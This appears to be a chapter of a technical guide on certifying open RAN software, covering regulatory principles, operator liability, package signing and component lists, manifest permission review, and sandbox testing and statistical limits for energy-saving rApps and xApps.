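In January 2025, the Global Coalition on Telecommunications (GCOT), founded by Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US, published voluntary principles for certifying open RAN products. Under these principles, industry should lead and government "should not lead in developing or operating certification programs", though governments may contribute expertise, fund laboratories or require certified products for their own networks.

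GCOT wants tests for conformance to specifications, interoperability between vendors, and performance. It prefers an informative assessment of security, with pass-or-fail tests only for some minimum requirements. Laboratories in different countries should be able to repeat one another's results and accept one another's certificates. Certificates should change as the standards change, and major software updates may require recertification.

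The principles suit base station equipment better than applications. They mention the RIC as part of the architecture, but list only the radio, distributed and central units for conformance tests. Their suggested tiers are also based on network size, from private sites to national carriers, whereas an application's danger depends on what it can change. A read-only rApp at a national carrier may need less testing than one that controls the only cell at a remote mine. GCOT partly recognises this, since it would allow stricter security for a small site such as an outpatient clinic.

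The case for industry leadership is based on knowledge and cost. The O-RAN specifications change too quickly for most regulators to follow, but the people who write them understand them. If every country designed its own tests, a small developer might have to pay for the same work several times, and probably only the large vendors that open RAN was meant to challenge would survive. Governments would still have access to the process, because the principles call for scrutiny by public bodies.

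However, the companies with the most influence over the tests may also compete with the developers who have to pass them, as platform vendors with their own rApps do. GCOT acknowledges that overrepresented groups could bias a programme and that certification will work only if operators demand it when they buy. An operator in a hurry can choose not to, and the people who would be unable to make emergency calls if an application failed have no say in the purchase.

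A workable division would let industry write and run the tests while regulators set the results that the network must achieve and inspect the evidence. Industry has the stronger claim to decide how a laboratory should test an interface, but no special claim to decide how long a town may go without emergency coverage. The principles allow this division, but an operator would then need more than a certificate to show that its network achieves the required results. India's approach gives government a larger role in the testing itself and adds the national step that GCOT wants to avoid.

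### Who answers for an outage when everyone met the specification

Suppose the energy-saving rApp keeps putting the business park's cell to sleep and the throughput rApp keeps waking it, until customers lose service for three hours. Both applications work as their developers specified, and the platform delivers every command correctly.

The regulator and customers will hold the operator responsible for a failure because its duties concern the service. Proof that each supplier met a specification does not discharge those duties. In 2024 Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million after a configuration error disrupted the UK's emergency call service in June 2023 and nearly 14,000 call attempts failed. Ofcom imposed the fine chiefly because BT lacked adequate warning systems and procedures for dealing with such a failure. After a conflict between rApps, an operator should expect similar questions about whether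 it had looked for conflicts and could switch the applications off.

UK law also allows people who suffer loss from a breach of the security duties to sue the operator, if Ofcom consents. The operator has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to comply. Its main evidence of those steps would be its records of the risk assessment, the tests and the limits it placed on the rApp.

Whether the operator can recover its losses from the suppliers depends mostly on the contracts. A developer that delivered what it promised has usually not broken its contract, so the operator bears the loss unless someone agreed beforehand to cover it. NSA and CISA warn that when components are incompatible, the responsible vendor can be hard to identify and the operator will have to bring several vendors together. Contracts can prepare for this by requiring each vendor to keep logs, join investigations and help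 disable its application within a fixed time. They should also state who pays when two compliant applications cause damage together. Small developers may be unable to accept much of that risk, in which case the operator has to price it in or insure against it.

Injured people can also claim compensation from the developer under product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused damage, but does not have to show negligence. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A developer therefore cannot rely only on having met its own specification.

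Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for injury and for certain damage to property and data, but the operator cannot claim for lost revenue. A claim would not be easy for the security guard in the basement, who would need to show that the rApp was defective and that the missing coverage worsened the injury. The developer could reply that the operator should never have allowed the rApp to control that cell.

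The table sets out the main duties and the evidence that each party should be able to produce.

| Place | Duty | Who holds it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Manage network and supplier risks (NIS2) | Operator | Written assessment of the application and its developer |
| EU | Report significant incidents (NIS2) | Operator | Incident log and the reports due at 24 hours, 72 hours and about one month |
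| EU | Keep access to emergency services uninterrupted | Operator providing voice services | Coverage measurements and a list of cells that must stay on |
| EU | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents (CRA, since 11 September 2026) | Developer | Copies of notifications and a record of when it learned of the problem |
| EU | Meet product security requirements (CRA, from 11 December 2027) | Developer | Risk assessment, technical file and declaration of conformity, with an outside assessment where the category requires it |
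| EU | Decide whether the application is high-risk (AI Act, from 2 December 2027) | Developer | Written reasons, plus compliance records if it is high-risk |
| UK | Reduce the risk of security compromises | Operator | Annual risk review, supplier contracts and network test results |
| US | Report large outages | Operator | Times, number of users affected and effect on emergency calls |
| US | Avoid prohibited suppliers | Operator and developer | Checks of ownership and components against current lists |
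| Japan | Notify the government before installing designated equipment | Designated operator | The filed plan, or the ministry's answer that none is needed |
| Japan | Meet technical standards and report serious accidents | Operator | Compliance records and accident reports |
| India | Certify listed equipment | Maker or importer | Certificate, or a written answer that none is needed |
| India | Connect only approved equipment and report security incidents | Operator | Government approval and the report due at six hours |

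## Checking the software package and the permissions it asks for

Once the tier and the legal duties are settled, the energy-saving vendor sends its rApp as a package, an archive that holds the program, the developer's signature and certificate, a list of software components and the manifest. The operator verifies the signature, reviews the components, scans them for known flaws and analyses the code. It then compares the permissions in the manifest with what the rApp is supposed to do, and registers or refuses the package.

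The rules for most of these steps are in ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (TS 104 104, 2025), and the tests are in its *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (TS 104 105, 2025). ETSI calls the developer the "Application Provider" and the operator the "Service Provider". "Shall" marks a mandatory requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Step | Wording | Clause in TS 104 104 V9.1.0 | Status | Nearest test in TS 104 105 V7.0.0 |
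|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | The package "shall be signed by the Application Provider prior to its delivery" | 5.3.2.1.1, PKG-2 | Mandatory | 6.9, X.509 certificates |
| Verify | The SMO "shall verify all Application package artifacts upon reception" | 5.3.2.1.1, PKG-5 | Mandatory | 6.9, X.509 certificates |
| List components | The vendor "shall provide the SBOM with every O-RAN software delivery package" | 6.3.1, SBOM-001 | Mandatory | 9.2, open-source component analysis |
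| Scan | The package "shall be tested by the Service Provider for known security vulnerabilities" | 5.3.2.1.1, PKG-7a | Mandatory | 8.2.1, vulnerability scanning |
| Analyse the code | "Static Application Security Testing" during development | Annex C.2.1 | Guidance only | 9.3, binary static analysis |
| Limit permissions | An xApp "should only have the required set of permissions" | 5.1.3.2 | Recommended | 6.12.2, authorisation and access control |

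The tests in the last column are an approximate match, because they apply to O-RAN components generally. For example, the certificate tests cover a certificate's structure, validity period, permitted uses and issuer, which a reviewer can also check on a signing certificate.

### What a signature proves

To sign a package, the developer computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the package. The operator computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key, which it finds in the developer's certificate. If the check succeeds, the package came from someone who held the private key, and nobody has changed it since it was signed.

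The certificate links the key to a company's name, and a certificate authority vouches for that link. The platform therefore needs the authority's "root" certificate before the package arrives. ETSI requires the root certificate to be sent separately over a trusted channel. Otherwise, an attacker who replaced the package could also replace the root certificate.

The operator then adds its own signature, which ties the package to that operator. The platform checks both signatures when it starts the application, so a package approved only by another operator will not start on this network, even if the developer's signature is valid.

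The specification requires the developer to sign every item in the package individually, but the control that implements this requirement also allows a single signature over the whole package. The operator should tell the vendor which method its platform requires.

Neither signature shows that the application behaves well. In Riggio's scenario of a compromised build pipeline, the package passes every signature check, but after a delay the attacker's code starts to skew the rApp's policies, and only under certain network loads. The signature helps only afterwards, when the operator can trace the package to its publisher and block everything else signed with the same key.

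### Does O-RAN require signing?

Both the O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 list of mandatory controls and the text that ETSI published contradict Riggio's claim that the specifications do not require code signing. Under clause 5.1.2.1, rApp packages "shall follow the security requirements and controls" of clause 5.3.2.1, which contains the mandatory signing and verification rules in the table. Clause 5.1.3.1 sets the same requirement for xApps. The latest changes listed in the ETSI edition date from March 2024, more than two years before Riggio's article appeared.

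The specifications are still weak on malicious logic, as Riggio argues. ETSI requires the developer to "certify" the package, so developers vouch for their own work. The suggested methods, such as penetration testing and malware checks, appear in an annex that is only guidance. The only testing the operator must do is for known vulnerabilities.

A platform might not follow a clause even if it is mandatory. An operator can test this in an afternoon by submitting one package with a single altered byte and another signed with a certificate from an unknown authority, both of which the platform should reject.

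The contract should name the edition of O-RAN's requirements and tests it relies on. ETSI's texts reproduce version 9 of the requirements and version 7 of the tests, but by July 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE had reached versions 15 and 13. ETSI's edition only recommends protection against an attacker who reinstalls an older, vulnerable software version, and the ALLIANCE has since tightened its rules on rollbacks.

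### Who could run a shared signing authority

ETSI leaves each operator to decide which certificate authorities it trusts. This is manageable for an operator with three suppliers, but a small developer that sells to thirty operators may have to satisfy thirty different policies. A shared authority would remove that burden, but the O-RAN ecosystem doesn't have one. Riggio points out that checking a signature takes milliseconds and that the main difficulty is organisational. Somebody has to choose the root authority, decide who gets a certificate and when to revoke it, and persuade operators to recognise one another's decisions.

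Platform vendors could set up a certificate scheme for rApps fastest, because they already run application directories, but they would then control market access for developers whose rApps compete with their own. The O-RAN ALLIANCE has a weaker conflict of interest, although its members include equipment vendors. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, seems better placed than either. It already oversees the root certificates behind eSIMs, the SIM cards that phones download, and it works with the ALLIANCE on security assurance. A commercial certificate authority could do the technical work under the GSMA's rules.

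Anyone who stole a shared authority's signing key could sign packages that every member operator would accept as genuine. An operator's own signature limits this risk only if the operator completes its other checks before signing.

### Components and known flaws

Most applications contain far more borrowed code than original code, so the next step is to identify their components. The software bill of materials (SBOM) must give each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies, along with any other identifiers available. ETSI accepts three standard machine-readable formats (SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID). The SBOM must not include vulnerabilities, because it would be out of date as soon as somebody discovered a new one. Instead, the operator compares the SBOM with public databases of known flaws, and repeats the comparison while the application is in use.

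The required list covers only the components that the developer used directly and, for open-source software, the components that those depend on, so it may miss a flawed component one level further down. The operator can ask for a complete list in the contract or generate its own from the delivered program. If the operator's list includes a library that the vendor's omits, the vendor should explain why.

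A vulnerable component does not always make the application vulnerable, because the application may never use the faulty part. One scanner, govulncheck, reported 13 known flaws in code that an open-source RIC component calls, and 19 more in libraries that the component includes but does not appear to call. A scanner that reads only the component list cannot tell these groups apart. Even some of the 13 may be harmless in practice. For example, one affects only a single type of processor.

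### How well code analysers work on RIC software

That output comes from *Assessing Supply Chain Risks in 5G O-RAN Components Using Static Analysis*, which Kumar, Yang and colleagues presented at a workshop of the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They used four common static analysers, which examine a program without running it, to check 12 components selected from two open-source near-real-time RICs, including platform services, development kits and xApps. The analysers had default or recommended settings. Two experts independently judged each alert, counting it as valid if the problem could plausibly cause harm in a realistic deployment, and as false if, for example, it occurred only in test code.

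| Analyser | What it looks for | Alerts | Valid | False | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| govulncheck | Known flaws in libraries | 39 | 22 | 17 | 56% |
| gosec | Insecure coding patterns | 68 | 31 | 37 | 46% |
| staticcheck | Programming errors and poor style | 15 | 4 | 11 | 27% |
| CodeQL | Unsafe patterns and flows of data | 14 | 1 | 13 | 7% |
| **All four** | | **136** | **58** | **78** | **43%** |

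The paper's headline figures, 57 valid issues and 65 false alerts, leave out CodeQL.

Some of the valid alerts matter for a live network. One xApp, which manages cell identities, used an old version of a library that reads the first byte of a field without checking whether the field is empty. A malformed message could crash the xApp. A newer version fixes the problem, so a reviewer who caught it would only have to ask for an update.

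A person needs to review the results because some alerts are false. One analyser flagged MD5, a hash function that is no longer secure, but the program used it only to generate identifiers. Severity labels were little help in finding the valid alerts, as CodeQL rated all 14 of its alerts high or critical and only one was valid.

A workable rule is to make the vendor explain each alert by pointing to the code in question, and to have the operator's staff check the serious alerts and a sample of the rest. An operator would miss real flaws if it let vendors dismiss alerts without evidence, but it would have to refuse nearly every package if it accepted only those with no alerts.

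The study is a limited guide to rApps because it covers open-source software for the near-real-time RIC, and commercial rApps may be better or worse. It also measures how often the analysers raise false alarms but not how many flaws they miss. Kumar and colleagues note that the tools mostly detect known patterns, so they have little chance of finding a backdoor that activates only under specific conditions, like the dormant code in Riggio's scenario.

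The operator may not be able to run these tools at all, because they worked on source code and a commercial vendor may deliver only the compiled program. Even with source code available, some tools failed on open-source components that would not compile in the test environment. If the operator has only the compiled program, it can use analysers made for compiled software or rely on the vendor's own reports. ETSI's annex says that vendors "must" share their analysis and penetration test results, but the annex is only guidance, so the operator needs to put this requirement in the contract.

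### Reading the manifest

ETSI calls the manifest the application descriptor. Clause 5.3.2.3.1 requires the descriptor to support rules on permissions and access, so its format must be able to include them, but the clause does not limit developers to requesting only the permissions an application needs. The table's recommendation to keep permissions to a minimum applies to xApps, and the corresponding clause on rApps does not include it. The O-RAN ALLIANCE reports that it strengthened its least-privilege requirements in 2025, which is another reason to cite a recent version.

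A simplified manifest for the energy-saving rApp might look like this:

```yaml
name: night-cell-sleep
version: 2.3.1
purpose: put lightly used cells to sleep at night
area: all 400 cells in the city
reads:
  - traffic count per cell, every 15 minutes
  - energy use per cell, every 15 minutes
  - alarms per cell, as they occur
  - handover records per phone, as they occur
controls:
  - cell state (awake or asleep)
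output:
  - one sleep plan per night, sent each afternoon
```

The reviewer asks which part of the stated purpose needs each permission on the list. The rApp needs traffic counts to predict which cells will be quiet, and energy readings to measure what it has saved. It needs alarms to avoid relying on a neighbouring cell that is out of order. It could not save energy without control of the cell state.

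The permission to access handover records is the excessive one, because the application's stated purpose does not concern individual phones. The request for a continuous stream of events is also suspicious, because an application that makes one plan a day has no obvious use for it.

The vendor may have a reasonable answer. For example, the rApp might need to know which neighbouring cells take over a sleeping cell's users. The operator can instead offer hourly totals for each pair of cells, which would provide this without revealing anyone's route through the city. The vendor can then send a corrected and newly signed package, or the operator can grant fewer permissions on the platform. The operator should not edit the manifest, because that would invalidate the vendor's signature.

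Refusing the records now is much easier than detecting their misuse later. In Riggio's example, once the open-source platform accepts the request, it automatically sends the data to the rApp every minute. An attacker who gets into the rApp can copy each delivery without making new requests, so the platform detects nothing unusual.

A package can also receive permissions that aren't listed in its manifest. Many platforms run applications on Kubernetes, a system for managing software containers. By default, Kubernetes gives each container a credential for its control system. Riggio explains that if several rApps share an area and nothing restricts traffic between them, an attacker could use this credential to find the other rApps and contact them directly. The reviewer should therefore read the deployment settings as well as the manifest, and disable the credential unless the vendor can show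 that the rApp needs it.

A manifest can also leave something out. If the code calls a service that the manifest does not list, the vendor has to explain the calls. Code review will not find every such call, so the prototype xApp store also compares the manifest with what the application does in a simulation.

Two of the remaining lines are justified but still affect later decisions. Control over all 400 cells is one reason the rApp was placed in the full tier, and the throughput rApp may also try to change the state of those cells, so the reviewer passes both facts to the people who study conflicts.

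### When the package contains a trained model

The energy-saving rApp predicts traffic with a trained model. The model's weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. A code analyser can check the program that loads the weights, but analysing the weights this way cannot show whether the model will put the wrong cell to sleep. The reviewer therefore needs information about how the developer produced the weights.

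ETSI's edition of the requirements has no section on machine-learning models. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 list of mandatory requirements covers model integrity, secure sourcing of data and protection against poisoned training data. It also includes differential privacy (adding noise to protect individuals), combining several models, and distilling one model into another. It seems unlikely that every application needs all three of these techniques. The operator should ask the vendor which requirements it has applied and why it considers the others irrelevant.

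The vendor should state who trained the model and whether training started from an existing model. The component list should include the name and version of any public model used. Recent versions of SPDX and CycloneDX have fields for models and datasets. The reviewer should also check the file format, because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens the file. A format that holds only data is safer.

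The vendor should say which networks the training data came from, which months it covers and which measurements it includes. A model trained on data from a country where the weekend falls on Friday and Saturday might put a business park's cell to sleep in the middle of a working Friday elsewhere. The operator can rarely verify the vendor's description, but including it in the signed package at least makes the vendor answerable for it. The operator can also use the description to decide what to test, in this case a normal Friday.

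The model's weights need their own version number and hash because they can change while the program stays the same. The package's signature covers the weights only if they are inside the package. If the platform stores and delivers the model separately through R1, a use case the O-RAN ALLIANCE added in July 2026, the vendor should sign the weights separately.

ETSI applies the same security requirements to application updates as to packages, but does not say whether new model weights count as an update, so the operator should define them as one in the vendor's contract. A model that keeps learning after installation is harder to approve because its weights soon differ from those the operator checked. The simplest solution is to require the vendor to freeze the weights and submit each retrained version for review.

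### Registering or refusing the package

The operator should always refuse a package with an invalid signature or a certificate from an unknown authority, even if the vendor promises to fix the problem later. A missing component list is less serious, and the operator can ask for it before continuing.

Known flaws are harder to handle. ETSI requires the developer to fix the vulnerabilities the operator finds, and says the catalogue of packages "shall be clear of vulnerable Application packages". Read literally, this could exclude an application because of a flaw in code it never runs. A more practical policy is to refuse packages with flaws in code the application can run, and to allow the others with a written justification and a deadline for the update. The operator should record this as a deliberate departure from the text, because an auditor may read the clause more strictly.

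The operator returns the first version of the energy-saving rApp because of the handover records. The vendor replaces them with hourly totals and signs the new package. If it passes the other checks, the operator adds its own signature and registers it. The record should include the hashes of the package and the weights, the component list, the scan results and the permissions granted.

A running application gets its identity after registration. For xApps, ETSI describes a start-up procedure in which the near-real-time RIC creates a random identifier for each running copy and the operator's certificate authority issues a certificate containing it. This certificate identifies the copy that sends a request, whereas the package signature identifies the publisher. Identifiers for rApps must also be unique and hard to guess.

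The component list remains useful long after registration. When someone discovers a flaw in a common library, the operator can find the affected applications in its catalogue within minutes, without waiting for every vendor to reply.

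## Testing the application before it touches the network

The operator has registered the energy-saving rApp, so it knows who published the package and what the rApp is allowed to do. It does not yet know which cells the rApp will choose or how the network will respond. To find out, it runs the rApp first in a sandbox, a test environment where it cannot affect customers, and then on the live network.

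The tests run from cheap and harmless to slow and risky, so that an application with an obvious fault fails early.

| Test | What the operator can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interface conformance | Whether the application's messages follow the specification | Whether its commands take effect or make sense |
| 2. Function in an emulator | Whether the whole loop works, from measurement to sleeping cell | How well it works on other traffic |
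| 3. Performance against a baseline | Energy saved and service lost, compared with something simpler | Behaviour in conditions that nobody included |
| 4. Missing, delayed or corrupted measurements | Whether bad data leads to bad commands | Faults and attacks that the testers did not think of |
| 5. Loss of contact with the platform | What happens to the cells when the application stops | How failures spread through a busy live platform |
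| 6. Live data without authority to act | What the application would decide on real inputs | How the network would respond |
| 7. Small live trial with rollback | The effect on real customers at a few cells | Rare failures, and effects at full scale |

An application in the standard tier takes the first five tests. The full tier adds the last two, which follow a study of conflicts. That study can reuse sandbox measurements, as the PACIFISTA framework does.

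The operator has to set its own pass marks. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Testing* (2025), a white paper by engineers from operators, laboratories and test equipment makers, calls a broadly applicable pass-or-fail test for these applications impossible. The specifications set no minimum performance, and two applications for the same job may work on different principles. A single operator can still write down what it requires of one application on its own cells, and it should do so before the tests start, because it is tempting to choose a pass mark that fits the result.

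According to *Understanding O-RAN*, O-RAN's rules forbid deploying an untrained machine learning model. The developer must train the model offline, and it must pass validation before it enters the platform's catalogue. Training on live data may only refine it afterwards. The rules set no required accuracy. In the security tests that ETSI published in June 2025, the machine learning chapter has a heading for one test, on poisoned training data, and the only text under it is "Void". The chapters on xApps and rApps cover signatures, identifiers and authorisation, but include no test of an application's decisions. The O-RAN ALLIANCE has issued later versions, so an operator should check whether the void clause now contains a test.

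### Whether a command takes effect

A conformance test compares messages with the specification. By the end of 2024 the O-RAN ALLIANCE had published such tests for A1, R1 and E2, among other interfaces. These tests are worth running first, since an rApp that sends malformed requests will fail every other test. But two products can conform and still not work together, because the specifications leave many options open.

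*OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen et al., 2026) connected two independently written open-source base stations to the same near-real-time RIC. In one of them, every function that handled control commands over E2 reported success without passing the command to the scheduler, the part of the base station that allocates PRBs, so an xApp would have received confirmation of a change that never happened. The opposite error arose because two versions of the E2 protocol interpret the same byte differently. The base station carried out the command, but the requesting side read the reply as meaning that it had not.

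The tests exposed seven defects, including some that crashed the shared controller. Five of the seven could not have appeared in a single-vendor system, because developers who write a RIC and a base station together build the same assumptions into both. A vendor's report of successful tests on its own equipment therefore does not cover the faults an open network is most likely to have.

The remedy is to measure each command's effect in the equipment that carries it out. Zhang and colleagues commanded various shares of the PRBs and then checked the second base station's scheduler, which had allocated exactly the right number each time. For the energy-saving rApp, the tester should check that a cell reported as asleep has stopped transmitting and is using less power. A commercial rApp that works through R1 and O1 may not have the faults of open-source E2 software, but the check takes little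 effort.

### Running the whole loop

Rodgers and Harvey's prototype xApp store shows how hard it can be to reach the stage of testing how an xApp controls the network. They designed a manifest that lists an xApp's name, version and licence, the RIC versions and computing resources it needs, its E2 service models and message types, and its dependencies and security settings. The prototype instead used a simpler file that some xApps already include.

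Once the manifest passes, a web tool called RICMON fetches the code, rearranges the files into a standard layout, builds a software container and helps install it on a "Pseudo-RIC", a test copy of the open-source controller from O-RAN SC. The Pseudo-RIC connects to a simulated network with moving phones, software base stations and generated traffic. If the xApp behaves there as its manifest declares, it becomes available for production RICs whose operators give the store access.

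The installation worked, but the xApps could only monitor the simulated network, not control it. The service models lacked the necessary support, and the software-only base stations appeared not to react to commands, although their documentation suggests that real hardware would. A traffic-steering xApp could therefore pass the test without steering any traffic.

Portability was also poor. Rodgers and Harvey tried four open-source RICs but built a test environment for only one, because the xApps they had were written for it. That RIC depended on a 2020 version of its operating system, which made newer tools difficult to connect. They also captured network traffic inside the Pseudo-RIC to find out what xApps were doing when they bypassed the platform's messaging layer, but could not observe anything meaningful. The store is a good model for automating the early checks, but a pass from it would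 be evidence only about monitoring.

Catalan-Cid, Aleixendri and colleagues (2026), in *ONDT*, did test control. They connected Juniper's two RICs to RICtest, a Keysight product that imitates base stations and phones, and ran an energy-saving rApp and xApp together. They chose a busy, a moderate and a quiet site from a mobile operator's records and emulated 72 hours of traffic with up to 1,000 active phones. The rApp predicted when a site's extra-capacity cell could sleep and sent a policy over A1, and the xApp turned that policy into an E2 command. If too many phones fell below 5 megabits per second, the rApp woke the cell.

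The pair cut energy use by about 35 percent, while the outage rate (service below the target speed) rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Catalan-Cid and colleagues wanted to show that the loop worked and left evaluating the algorithm to other work, so these figures are not a forecast for another network. Only extra-capacity cells could sleep, and coverage cells stayed on. The experiment therefore did not test the most dangerous case for the business park, in which the only cell goes to sleep.

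Download speeds also dipped whenever the emulator changed the number of phones, and the researchers excluded those dips as artefacts. They were probably right to do so, but real phones can also arrive all at once, for example when a train pulls in. An operator should agree with the vendor on what to exclude before anyone sees the results.

### Simulator, emulator or field trial

| Environment | What is real | Strength | Weakness |
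|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Past measurements | Cheap, and can cover months | The network cannot respond to the application |
| Simulator | The application, and sometimes the RIC | Any layout and any traffic | The base stations and radio signals are models |
| Interface emulator, such as RICtest | The application, the RICs and their interfaces | The whole control loop over days of traffic | The phones and radio signals are models |
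| Hardware emulator, such as Colosseum | Radios and base station software | Realistic radio conditions that testers can repeat | The number of radios limits its size |
| Field trial | Everything | Real customers and equipment | Nobody can repeat the conditions, and mistakes reach customers |

Colosseum, at Northeastern University in the United States, sends signals from real radios through hardware that imitates the effects of distance, obstacles and movement, so two versions of an application can be tested under exactly the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues replayed one set of radio conditions five times in a smaller laboratory of this kind, and the KPIs agreed to within a median of 0.5 percent. But their laboratory had one base station serving one modem, and they could vary little except signal strength.

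Simulators allow far more variety, though detailed ones are slow. In the same study, simulating eight seconds of a network with four cells and six phones took about two minutes. At that speed, simulating a ten-hour night would take more than six days. According to the study's fitted run-time model, doubling both the cells and the phones multiplies the time by more than four. Detailed simulation therefore suits an xApp that acts within a second better than an rApp that plans whole nights for 400 cells. For the rApp, an interface emulator with simpler radio models is more practical.

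A simulator's close match with real measurements is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because different networks can produce the same KPIs. Zhang and colleagues adjusted a simulator until its error on the monitored measurements fell from 18.9 to 10.3 percent, yet only about four of its eleven numerical settings had moved towards their true values. A simulator could reproduce last month's traffic well and still be wrong about where users go when a cell sleeps, so the operator should also test it on past outages, when cells were actually off.

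Operators still rely on field tests to answer questions that laboratory tests cannot. In September 2026, for example, Orange was preparing to test the claimed radio-efficiency gains of Nokia's AI-RAN platform on its live network (Blackman, 2026, *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing*).

### Comparing it with something simpler

Energy savings should be measured against a fixed rule that an engineer would write, such as putting a cell to sleep after 15 minutes of low use. A network where every cell stays on is a less fair baseline, because almost any rule for switching off empty cells will beat it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to put cells to sleep, it only matched a hand-tuned rule on their overall score, although it broke the service limits less often. An operator might reasonably pay for fewer violations, but it should know that they are the benefit it is paying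 for.

Service results should be reported alongside energy results. In the same study, an xApp whose commands were not checked saved 11.1 percent of the energy under changing conditions, but broke the limits on cell load and signal quality about a ninth of the time. Under steady conditions it broke them about a third of the time, so testing only under changing conditions, which look harder, would have given too favourable an impression.

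The tester should vary load, movement and radio conditions together as well as one at a time. The energy-saving rApp might cope with a busy Friday or a failed neighbouring cell, but not both at once. Test scenarios should include a trade fair, a night when traffic on a nearby motorway moves through the area, and a neighbouring site that is out of service. O-RAN's end-to-end tests already include emergency calls on an overloaded network. The operator should repeat these tests while the cells chosen by the rApp are asleep, making the calls from where coverage is weakest, such as the basement on the business park.

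### Inputs the model has not seen

*AI-Native Open RAN* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that learned controllers may perform worse when traffic, radio conditions, movement or network layout differ from those in training. In *RANPilot*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a working 5G testbed by taking models trained on one layout and making routine changes, such as adding a cell.

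One model was designed to detect faults from the network's key performance indicators (KPIs). After the researchers connected two radio units to one distributed unit, its accuracy was 30.3 percent and it detected none of the faults. In a layout with two neighbouring cells, its accuracy was 50.1 percent because it classified ordinary interference between the cells as an illegal transmission. Fully adapted versions of the same model reached 99.9 and 99.8 percent.

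In one test, only 8 percent of the traffic after a cell was added differed markedly from the training data, but the errors of a model that predicted download speeds were concentrated in that 8 percent. An average over a whole night could hide such a failure, so the tester should report results separately for the inputs least like the training data.

With continued training on new data, the fault detector took about 20 minutes to recover in the first layout and 24 in the second. A model that controlled handovers and PRBs took 26 minutes after a cell was added. These times do not apply to an application whose weights the vendor has frozen, as the operator required of the energy-saving rApp, because its performance would stay poor until a retrained version had passed review. Freezing the weights is still sensible, but the operator then has to rerun the tests before changing the network and keep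 the rApp away from the affected cells if the rApp fails.

Yu and colleagues emulate a planned change, generate the measurements it would probably produce, and retrain the model on them before the change takes place. After this retraining, the fault detector started at 89.1 percent in the first layout and 97.5 percent in the second. An operator could also use the artificial data only to test the model, without retraining it. The method works less well for a new site with no history, and it does not cover unplanned changes.

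Attackers can also construct inputs to cause errors. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can see an application's inputs and decisions but not its model. The attacker trains a copy on those examples, searches for small changes to the inputs that make the copy fail, and applies them to the real application. An xApp acts too quickly for the attacker to compute a new change for every input, so the attacker prepares one that works on many. The attack degraded both a power-saving rApp and an xApp that classifies interference, even after the researchers applied two standard defences.

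The attacker must be able to alter the measurements, so restricting who can write to the platform's shared data is probably a better protection than either defence. The operator should still run the attack in the sandbox. If small changes to the traffic counts can make the rApp switch off a busy cell, the platform needs a separate limit on that command.

### Broken measurements and lost connections

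Ordinary faults are much more common than attacks, and easier to simulate. The O-RAN ALLIANCE white paper recommends tools that can alter any field in a message, stop and restart a software container, and limit the memory and processors it can use. These tools are meant mainly for testing the network's own components, but the same tests suit applications.

For the energy-saving rApp, the most important case is a missing traffic count. If the rApp treats a blank as zero, a busy cell with a broken counter looks empty, and the rApp puts it to sleep. The tester should remove the counts for one cell, then for a whole district, then for a single evening hour. The tester should also test late data separately, because the rApp could mistake low counts from yesterday's holiday for today's. Corrupted data can be harder to recognise, because a count in the wrong unit may be a thousand times too small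 and still be a valid number.

In each case, the rApp should leave the cell awake and report that it lacks reliable data. Saving no energy that night is an acceptable result. An rApp that substitutes estimates may also be acceptable, but only if the vendor declares how long it will rely on them.

To test a loss of contact, the operator stops the rApp at one in the morning, while cells are asleep, and checks whether they wake on time and whether anything else can wake them if a neighbouring site fails. When the rApp restarts, it should read the current state of the cells before sending commands. The operator should also cut the connection just after the rApp submits a plan but before it receives a reply. A poorly written rApp may submit the plan again, or treat the submission as failed and lose track of the sleeping cells.

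The connection between the platform and the base stations needs to be tested in the same way. One defect that Zhang and colleagues found, on real radio hardware, was that a RIC crashed when a base station disappeared during a session. A sandbox would not expose this defect if every connection in it stayed up.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an application makes 3,000 decisions in the sandbox without a failure. If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^3000. The upper limit on p comes from setting this chance to 5 percent:

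(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the true failure rate were higher than about 1 in 1,000, a clean run this long would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The operator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.)

An xApp that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so this result still allows about 86 bad decisions a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the operator would need about 259,000 clean trials. The energy-saving rApp makes only one decision per night for each of 400 cells, so the same limit allows almost three bad decisions a week. A few slow downloads may be acceptable, but three losses of emergency coverage a week would not be. No practical number of sandbox trials will rule out a failure that rare, so the platform should block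 any command to switch off cells that provide the only coverage.

Even the limit of 1 in 1,000 is too optimistic if the trials are correlated. Suppose the 3,000 decisions come from 30 simulated nights with 100 cells each. All the cells on one night share the same weather, holidays and football matches, so whatever makes the rApp fail on one cell may make it fail on many. In the extreme case, all 100 decisions succeed or fail together, and the operator has in effect run only 30 trials. The limit then rises from 0.1 percent to 9.5 percent.

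In most cases, decisions made on the same night are partly correlated. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per night and ρ is the correlation between them. With 100 decisions per night and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the limit is about 1.1 percent. A clean record has no failures to compare, so it cannot be used to estimate ρ, and the cautious choice is to count each night as one trial.

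A limit in *OpenTwin* follows similar logic. The system estimates how wrong its predictions tend to be from n separate stretches of operation, and it cannot certify an error rate below 1/(n + 1). With 39 stretches, the lowest rate it could certify was 2.5 percent.

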